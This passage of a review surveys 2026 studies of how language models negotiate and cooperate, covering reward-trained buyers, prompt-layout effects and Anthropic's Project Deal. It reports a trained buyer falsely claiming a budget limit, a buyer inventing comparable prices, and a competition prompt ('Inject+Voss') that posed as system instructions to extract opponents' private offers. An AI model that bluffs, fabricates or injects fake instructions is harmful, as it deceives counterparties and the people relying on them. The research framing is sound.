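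Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. Their evidence is thin, consisting mainly of the stable deal rate, longer conversations and one pair of transcripts. But their appendix reports that conversations became shorter in the last phase when a worthwhile deal was possible. The buyer may instead have learned which offers this particular seller tends to accept.

The transcripts suggest how the trained model used low openings. In the cologne negotiation, the untrained buyer opened at $50, then said $56 was its maximum and paid that. The trained buyer opened at $10, and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, then claimed it could go no higher than $30, and the seller accepted. The claim was false, since the buyer had another $26 to spend, but a successful bluff earns the same reward as an honest argument.

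### The trained buyer against reasoning models

Liu and colleagues then had the trained buyer and 15 other model versions negotiate four times over each of 128 products that were not in the training data. The seller was the same Qwen model as in training. The surplus share covers only closed deals, and the last column shows how often the buyer offered more than its budget.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate | Surplus share | Over budget |
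|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained on surplus | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.839 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.438 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.354 | 84.4% | 0.429 | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.370 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0.324 | 91.8% | 0.327 | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning off | 0.286 | 78.1% | 0.403 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0.261 | 85.9% | 0.329 | 1.6% |
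| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning on | 0.234 | 77.5% | 0.349 | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on | 0.117 | 67.0% | 0.172 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, chat-tuned | 0.112 | 79.3% | 0.168 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, same model before training | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.239 | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, chat-tuned | −0.007 | 74.8% | 0.158 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (earlier version), reasoning on | −0.007 | 66.8% | 0.095 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | −0.063 | 58.4% | 0.127 | 9.8% |
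| Qwen3-4B, chat-tuned | −0.113 | 51.6% | 0.090 | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-30B (earlier version), reasoning off | −0.218 | 52.9% | 0.050 | 25.4% |

GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on closed more than 91% of their deals, about as many as the trained buyer. But they captured only 33% to 44% of the surplus on those deals, while the trained buyer captured 84%. They understood the limit and stayed within it, and the prompt told every buyer to spend as little as possible, but they still got worse prices. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models complete deals but doesn't make them push hard enough for a good price.

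The five models tested with reasoning on and off show this more clearly, because they faced the same opponent in both settings. Reasoning raised the average reward in four of the five. For GPT-5.4, it raised the deal rate by about 7 points but the surplus share by only 1 point, within the margin of error. DeepSeek-V3.1 also closed more deals with reasoning, and its share stayed the same. For gpt-oss-120b, reasoning lowered the share from 0.403 to 0.349. It raised the share for the two weakest models, but from a very low level. Reasoning therefore mostly made these buyers more reliable, much as it shortened GPT-5.2's contract negotiations without improving its split.

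This is the most direct test so far of whether reasoning makes a model haggle harder, but it covers only buyers. It also doesn't compare reasoning with no thinking, because every buyer was prompted to write a short thought before each offer.

The trained buyer did better than the others partly because it had practiced against this seller in about 30,000 negotiations, while the others had no practice against it. Before training, the same model earned almost nothing, so its size and instruction tuning don't explain its success. The gain came from training it with a reward for surplus, without any long reasoning.

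### Imitation and selective concessions

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a much smaller model, the 4-billion-parameter chat-tuned Qwen3, with a method called SocialRL, which gives a reward from 0 to 1 at the end of each conversation based on the outcome. The six tasks were two games of dividing items, two kinds of price haggling, negotiating a job offer and scheduling a meeting.

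In CaSiNo, one of the division games, two campers share packages of food, water and firewood. The untrained model conceded too much in 17.3% of games, compared with 29.4% after supervised fine-tuning on example negotiations and 13.6% after reinforcement learning. Hua and colleagues started reinforcement learning for this game from the untrained model and tested the supervised version separately, so reinforcement learning didn't correct a problem that supervised fine-tuning had introduced.

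The reinforcement-trained model made concessions mainly on the item it valued least. In one example, the untrained model asked for all three food packages and dropped to one after a single rejection, while the trained model insisted on at least two. The trained model also used polite wording in 59% of its messages, up from 16% before training.

Imitation had the opposite effect on haggling over Craigslist listings, where it made the buyer much tougher. Hua and colleagues measured each offer by its position between the buyer's target price and the list price. On an item with a target of $209 and a list price of $275, their averages correspond to these offers:

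| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The fully trained buyer conceded $99 over these offers and the untrained buyer conceded $27, but the trained buyer still offered less at every step. An ambitious opening mattered more than making small concessions, as it did when o3 was selling.

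Reinforcement learning failed on this task when Hua and colleagues skipped the imitation stage. The untrained model opened below its target in only 3% of games, so there were few low openings to reinforce. Imitation raised that figure to 71%. The larger Qwen3-30B evidently opened low often enough to learn from those openings without examples.

Imitation also nearly stopped the buyer from revealing its private target price, which appeared in more than half of its messages before training and only 1% after imitation. The share of messages citing market prices or comparable items rose from 4% to 30%. The buyer had no information about comparable prices, so it made some of these references up.

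Models that bargained harder after reward training reached fewer agreements in some tasks but not in others. On the task from *Deal or No Deal?*, the reinforcement-trained model failed to reach a deal in 0.5% of games, compared with 4.5% for the imitation-trained version. In scheduling, trained models booked fewer meetings (74%, against 92% for a model trained only on haggling) but got their user's favourite slot more than twice as often.

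Training on one task helped mainly on similar tasks. Training on Craigslist haggling raised the score on a second haggling task from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on scheduling lowered the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17 and the job-offer score from 0.48 to 0.31.

Hua and colleagues also prompted the untrained model to state what its counterparty wanted and predict its next move, and the model's average score over four tasks fell from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on GPT-5.2's examples of the same reasoning raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 after training on the actions alone. Among the trained models, those that better predicted the counterparty's next move tended to score higher, but those that better guessed what it wanted did not. This fits Cosentino and colleagues' finding that reasoning models identify the other side's priorities without using them.

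### Sellers of four sizes

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* compares the effect of the same training on four chat-tuned Gemma 4 models, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. The researchers trained them to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. The reward was the contract's value to the seller, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus small penalties for badly formatted messages and long conversations. The penalty for failing to reach a deal was 0.3 points, so even the worst contract was better than none. The buyer in the Qwen3-30B study, by contrast, could walk away without a penalty.

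The researchers trained each seller against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini and tested it in 1,152 negotiations with two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They first used one learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the model's weights) for all sizes, then tried tripling it. These are the average scores, with a failed negotiation counted as −0.3:

| Seller | Before training | Shared rate, 104 updates | Tripled rate, 56 updates |
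|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the shared learning rate, the smallest model barely improved, because the deals it closed became more valuable but it closed fewer of them. Tripling the rate helped, so its failure to improve was partly due to the training settings. Even then, it scored below the 12B model without bargaining training.

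Training at ten times the rate raised the smallest model's average score by 0.050 but made the model worse in ways the score did not reflect. Nearly 92% of its messages leaked a fragment of computer code to the buyer, and more than half began with "I appreciate". In the negotiations it lost, it repeated much the same refusal to concede through all 12 rounds. It improved only against GPT-5.6-Terra, a later model from the same family as its training opponents, scoring 0.112 more than before training. Against Claude Sonnet 5 it scored 0.012 less, a difference that could be due to chance.

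Other results were also weaker than the averages suggest. On used-car sales, a type of deal the models weren't trained on, only two of the eight gains at the main learning rates were clearly above zero. The 31B model trained at the tripled learning rate had the best overall score, but it opened as if it were the buyer in 78% of its car negotiations. The researchers trained each version only once, and the two smaller models had a different architecture from the larger ones, so the effect of model size remains uncertain.

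The larger sellers became tougher, opening with high demands and then conceding some ground. At the tripled rate, the 12B seller named specific terms in its first message in 77% of negotiations, up from 2%, and the 31B seller did so in almost 100%, up from 26%. The sellers would have scored about 0.75 if the buyers had accepted those openings, but they ended up about 0.13 lower.

Some of the sellers' gain came from finding contracts worth more to the two sides combined. At the shared learning rate, the buyers lost about 90% of what the 12B and 31B sellers gained, so most of the gain came from taking a larger share. At the tripled rate, the buyers lost only about half as much as the sellers gained. Rewarding a model for one side's value can therefore teach it both to bargain harder and to find better contracts, in proportions that vary with the learning rate.

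The penalty for failure probably kept these sellers from becoming as stubborn as the agents in *Deal or No Deal?*. All but the smallest closed nearly every deal. Bergemann and colleagues report the opposite problem in their bilateral-trade study, where reinforcement learning restored the deal rate but reduced surplus.

### Selfish and moral versions of GPT-4o

A developer can also teach a model a set of preferences without any bargaining practice. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on a small set of worked examples from economic games. They calculated the best action in each game for one kind of player, wrote out the reasoning, and trained the model to imitate it. One version learned to act like *homo economicus*, who maximizes their own payoff, and the other like *homo moralis*,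 who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

The economists Alger and Weibull's formula for *homo moralis* gives weight κ to the payoff a player would get if the other player copied its action, and weight 1 − κ to its actual payoff. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both players get 200 if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the keeper gets 300. When the partner gives, giving is worth 200 and keeping is worth 300(1 − κ) + 100κ. When the partner keeps, giving is worth 200κ and keeping is worth 100. Either way, giving is better when κ is above one half. Players with different values of κ face the same rules and payoffs and differ only in their preferences.

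Lu and colleagues report that the original GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded too little to payoffs. The fine-tuned versions acted more consistently with their assigned preferences in the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. This is good evidence that the training target can set the behaviour, because both fine-tuned versions started from the same model and went through the same kind of training. We would also expect this result from teaching a model the answers to similar games.

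A task outside the training examples is a better test. Lu and colleagues had each model repeatedly set prices for one of two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged the firms to keep prices high, the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the selfish version charged less, and the moral version charged the least. When the prompt emphasized competition, the selfish version charged the equilibrium price, the original charged somewhat more, and the moral version charged well below it.

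The moral version was the most aggressive competitor, even though a moral player in the prisoner's dilemma is the more cooperative one. The formula seems to predict the reverse, because two firms earn more when both charge the monopoly price than when they undercut each other. The model may have learned a general idea of fair dealing, including towards customers, instead of the formula. A preference that makes a model cooperative in one setting can make it compete hard in another.

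### Opponents that weren't in training

Trained toughness partly survives a change of opponent. Liu and colleagues tested their buyer against GPT-5.4 as the seller, and against versions of the Qwen seller that they told to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer. The table compares its average reward and deal rate with those of GPT-5.4 as a buyer with high reasoning:

| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Deals | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward | Deals |
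|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as in training | 0.766 | 92% | 0.402 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.408 | 75% | 0.182 | 91% |
| Qwen, begging | 0.695 | 77% | 0.380 | 89% |
| Qwen, insulting | 0.499 | 73% | 0.227 | 64% |
| Qwen, unyielding | 0.117 | 40% | 0.026 | 7% |

(For the insulting and unyielding sellers, the paper's main text gives lower rewards for the GPT-5.4 buyer, 0.126 and −0.001, than its appendix, which is the source of the figures here.)

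The trained buyer earned the higher reward every time. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, though, its reward fell by almost half and it lost a quarter of its deals, so some of its original advantage came from familiarity with its original opponent. The GPT-5.4 buyer earned less against that seller but closed more deals, so it might be the better agent for a user who needs the item, despite paying more.

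In the Gemma study, the smallest seller trained at the tripled rate improved without depending on a single buyer, while the version trained at the tenfold rate did well only against buyers from the model family it had trained with. Stronger training against a narrow set of opponents can evidently produce tactics that exploit those opponents. The study recommends testing against buyers from more than one model family.

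The main experiments in these 2026 reinforcement-learning studies used other language models as opponents, so the 2017 warning about people remains untested on modern agents. A buyer that takes 0.84 of the surplus on closed deals needs to close only about 48% of its negotiations to match the GPT-5.4 buyer's average reward of 0.402. The toughest agent in *Deal or No Deal?* reached agreement with people 57% of the time, but both sides could do well in that game, and people offered a sixth of the surplus might walk away more often.

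## Do the differences survive a change of prompt or opponent?

The buyer trained on surplus earned about half as much reward against a seller it hadn't faced in training. GPT-4o mostly stopped cooperating when its prompt asked for reasoning steps. A difference between models measured with one prompt and one opponent may therefore not hold in other negotiations.

### The same game in different layouts

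Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how much the presentation of a prompt can change cooperation. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, earning 3 points each if both cooperated, 1 each if both defected, and 5 and 0 if only one defected. The prompt included a persona, a short description of the player as strategic and trying to maximize its payoff. The researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time and ran each version 30 times:

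- The persona appeared as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.
- The game description used the standard terms, moral ones ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or terms about risk.
- The record of past rounds appeared as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
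|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona layout | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Game description | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Layout of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as a paragraph and 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list. Switching to the list lowered each copy's score by about 1.5 points per round. The layout of past rounds mattered much less, and only GPT-5.2's shift was statistically significant. Picking the largest difference among several versions also makes weak effects look stronger than they are.

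Some of the drop could come from formatting errors. The simulation counts a reply as a defection if it can't parse an action from it after one retry, so a layout that produced more unreadable replies would make a model appear less cooperative. But errors would have to be very common to explain a 75-point shift.

The effect of the persona's format also depended on the opponent. Ye and colleagues had each model play four scripted opponents: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that chose at random, and one that copied the model's previous move. Switching GPT-5.2's persona from a paragraph to a list changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points against these scripts, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also changed more against copies of themselves, while DeepSeek changed 9 points less against a copy than against the scripts.

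Self-play can magnify a difference between models because switching the model changes both players at once. The gaps that *CoopShift* and Shah et al. found in self-play might therefore be smaller against a fixed partner.

Prompt layout can matter even against a partner that never reacts. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports that GPT-5.2, playing against the constant cooperator, earned 2.00 more points per round when its persona was a table instead of a paragraph. Cooperating with this opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest possible gap. GPT-5.2 must therefore have almost always cooperated when given the paragraph and defected when given the table.

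### Familiar words and reasoning

A model may also respond to the name of a well-known game instead of its payoffs. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested this by swapping the consequences of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary version, two prisoners who both cooperate each serve one year, and two who both defect each serve three. In the flipped version, two who both defect each serve one year, and two who both cooperate each serve three. A prisoner who cooperates alone in the flipped version goes free, while the other serves five years.

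Ong tested two chat-tuned models, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, 20 times in each condition and recorded the first move each time. The table shows how often they chose the action that is better for both players if both choose it, whatever its label. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary game first and the flipped game second.

| Wording | Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
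| Named as the iterated prisoner's dilemma | GPT-4o | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| | Mistral-Nemo | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Not named, but with prisoners and the usual action words | GPT-4o | 100%, 70% | 100%, 35% |
| | Mistral-Nemo | 100%, 0% | 90%, 15% |
| Neutral, with actions X and Y | GPT-4o | 75%, 70% | 95%, 100% |
| | Mistral-Nemo | 100%, 90% | 89%, 75% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always answered "cooperate", even in the flipped version, where this was the selfish move. In their reasoning, they mentioned tit-for-tat, a famous strategy that starts by cooperating. A researcher who counted only the labels would have recorded perfect cooperation in both versions.

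Reasoning made GPT-4o follow the payoffs less closely when the familiar words were present and more closely when they weren't. With the familiar words, GPT-4o recognized the prisoner's dilemma and carried over some of its usual payoffs, which led it to the wrong action. This difference is only 14 versus 7 runs out of 20, so it may be partly due to chance.

Besides changing the labels to X and Y, the neutral version replaced years in prison with dollars lost and called the game a competition, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the labels. However, neutral labels also changed how much the larger models tested by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cooperated. Ong included no reasoning-trained models and looked only at the first round. Still, these results suggest that an experiment with one wording could find that reasoning helps, hurts or does nothing.

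### Prompt effects compared with gaps between models

The next table compares the prompt effects with two of the main gaps between kinds of model. The comparison is rough because Li and Shirado used one-shot games and the other studies used repeated ones.

| What changed | Tested on | Change in cooperation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Persona layout (Ye and colleagues) | Four models | 8 to 78 |
| Game description (Ye and colleagues) | Four models | 3 to 19 |
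| Layout of past rounds (Ye and colleagues) | Four models | 1 to 14 |
| Reasoning version instead of ordinary version, prisoner's dilemma (Li and Shirado) | Five pairs | Falls of 3 to 100 |
| Aligned version instead of base version, donation game (*CoopShift*) | Seven lineages | From a rise of 2 to a fall of 95 |

A small gap measured with one prompt is weak evidence of a difference between models. Reasoning lowered Claude 3.7's cooperation by 4 points, a smaller effect than many changes of wording had. The drops of 79 to 100 points in the OpenAI, Google and Qwen pairs are much larger than the effects of the game description or history layout, but about as large as the biggest persona effects.

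Cooperation fell in all 15 of Li and Shirado's comparisons, and a quirk that affects each model differently probably wouldn't produce such a consistent result. But every pair received the same prompts, with no stated goal, so the fall could be a common reaction to those prompts. The gap in cooperation mostly disappeared when Tewolde and colleagues gave newer models a stated goal.

### One model and hundreds of prompts

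Instructions can also change how a model haggles. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. In the paper's first version, which covers about 120,000 negotiations and 253 participants, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a chat-tuned model, so the agents differed only in their prompts. Liang and Xu give 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers for the final version.

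Each agent negotiated against every other agent over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The organizers scored agents on the value they claimed, the total value they created, the impression they left on the other side and how few turns they needed. They also had GPT-4.5 rate from 0 to 100 how much each prompt emphasized warmth, and estimated the effects of warmth and dominance separately.

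Agents with warmer prompts closed more deals and earned more points in the negotiations over several issues. But among closed deals, they earned fewer points than colder agents, while dominant agents claimed more. Warm agents can still earn more overall, despite conceding more in each deal, because they reach more deals.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes several of the prompts:

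- "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away, so it struggled to claim value.
- "Therapist 2.0" told its agent to build rapport, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.
- "NegoMate", the overall winner, had its agent work through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away limits before negotiating.
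- "Inject+Voss" sent messages that looked like system instructions and asked opponents to list their opening, middle and final offers. It claimed a lot of value by tricking them into revealing private information.

NegoMate's success suggests that chain-of-thought prompting can help a chat-tuned model bargain, but its prompt also contained a detailed preparation method, so we can't separate their effects. The "Inject+Voss" tactic depends on opponents that obey instructions in the text addressed to them, so its results against other agents don't show how it would do against people.

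Because participants chose their own prompts, warm prompts might have been better written in other ways. The scoring also rewarded a good impression, which would favour warm agents in the overall ranking but can't explain why they closed more deals.

We can't tell from this evidence what share of the variation in outcomes came from the prompts, because opponents, roles and chance also affected the results, and the main regressions included only two features of a prompt. There is some evidence that the best prompts had a stable advantage. In resampled results from a preliminary round, 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to produce the same winner in at least 95% of simulated competitions. A direct estimate of the prompts' share would compare the variation between agents' average scores with the variation between individual negotiations by the same agent.

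### Stronger and weaker agents in one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the model and the instructions in a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them over Slack without asking for approval, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market and honoured the deals from one. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two copies, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. It also had Claude read the interviews to identify people who asked for aggressive bargaining. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

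| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 points (*p* = 0.057) | +5.2 points (*p* = 0.43) |
| Price received by the seller | +$2.68 (*p* = 0.030) | +$0.95 after adjusting for the asking price (*p* = 0.275) |
| Price paid by the buyer | −$2.45 (*p* = 0.015) | +$0.56 (*p* = 0.778) |

The average item sold for $20.05, so having Opus was worth about 12–13% of the price for both buyers and sellers. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic acknowledges that the price effects may be somewhat overstated, because Opus agents might have found better opportunities as well as bargained better.

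One example suggests how Opus got higher prices than Haiku. Like o3, Opus started higher. It listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer negotiate it down to $35.

The buyer's model mattered too. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although these averages cover different items.

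Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The 95% interval for aggressive buyers runs from roughly $3 less to $4.50 more, so the data can't rule out a saving as large as the one from using Opus. Before the adjustment for asking prices, aggressive sellers also received about $6 more per item, mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Some of those items may have been worth more, but asking a high price is also a way to bargain hard, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect of the instructions.

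The competition covered a much wider range of instructions, from ruthless tactics to detailed planning, and participants could test and revise them. Project Deal used a short interview and had 69 participants, so it provides much less data for detecting differences.

Opus and Haiku come from the same developer and differ in size and capability, so Project Deal doesn't show whether reasoning training, preference tuning or something else gave Opus its advantage. A stronger model might also lose that advantage against another developer's model. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different developers, swapping the buyer and seller roles moved the split by 7 to 18 points.

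### One buyer against three sellers

A buyer's share of the surplus can depend on the seller, as in this example with illustrative numbers. The buyer can pay up to 50 and the seller's cost is 30, so the surplus is 20. The buyer makes up to four offers, and the seller accepts the first one that meets its minimum for that round. The firm buyer offers 34, 36, 38 and 40, then leaves. The flexible buyer offers 36, 40, 43 and 46.

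| Seller | Minimum price in rounds 1–4 | Firm buyer | Flexible buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned | 42, 36, 32, 30 | Pays 36, share 0.70 | Pays 40, share 0.50 |
| Reasoning-trained | 46, 43, 40, 38 | Pays 40, share 0.50 | Pays 43, share 0.35 |
| Bargaining-trained | 49, 47, 45, 44 | No deal, share 0 | Pays 46, share 0.20 |

Which buyer looks better depends on the sellers in the test. The firm buyer behaves the same way against every seller, but its share ranges from 0 to 0.70. It gets a larger share than the flexible buyer against the first two sellers and a smaller share against the third. Against an even mix of chat-tuned and bargaining-trained sellers, both buyers would average a share of 0.35.

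The example assumes that a reasoning-trained seller is tougher than a chat-tuned one, which isn't always true, as o4-mini's house sales showed.

### What an evaluator should report

Someone comparing kinds of model should keep the following conditions the same for every model and report them:

- **Checkpoint.** The exact version matters because cooperation can change between neighbouring stages of training, as it did in Nemotron-Cascade.
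- **Reasoning setting.** This includes whether reasoning was on, the effort level or token limit, and any request in the prompt to think step by step. Without the last detail, a chat-tuned model that wrote out its reasoning could pass for one that answered directly.
- **Goal.** This includes any instruction to maximize points. In haggling, it also includes the target price, the limit and any statement about patience, which strongly affected the split in Liang and Xu's games.
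- **Visible history.** The report should state how many past rounds the model could see and what the prompt said about future rounds. In *CoopShift*, the number of visible rounds alone changed the gap between base and aligned models.

The list should also include the opponent's model, prompt and role. Keeping these conditions the same makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold under different ones. To find out, the evaluator needs to repeat the whole comparison with different wording and opponents, and check whether the gap between the models keeps its direction and rough size. The gap can stay the same even when the models' individual scores change a lot.

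Ye and colleagues propose a Social Simulation Audit Card for reporting such checks. Researchers state their claim, choose which parts of the set-up to change, and decide before seeing the results what would count as the claim surviving. They then report the size of each effect and label the claim robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. Ye and colleagues give the label "sensitive to implementation" to the finding that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably in the prisoner's dilemma.

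Testing every combination of the three personas, three game descriptions and four history formats would take 36 prompts, or 1,080 games per model against one opponent at 30 runs each. Changing one part at a time takes 300 games at most, but it can miss combined effects, such as reasoning helping with one wording and hurting with another. Ye and colleagues recommend concentrating on the choices most relevant to the claim. Comparing one model's haggling with reasoning on and off, under two sets of instructions and against two opponents, takes only eight conditions for each role.
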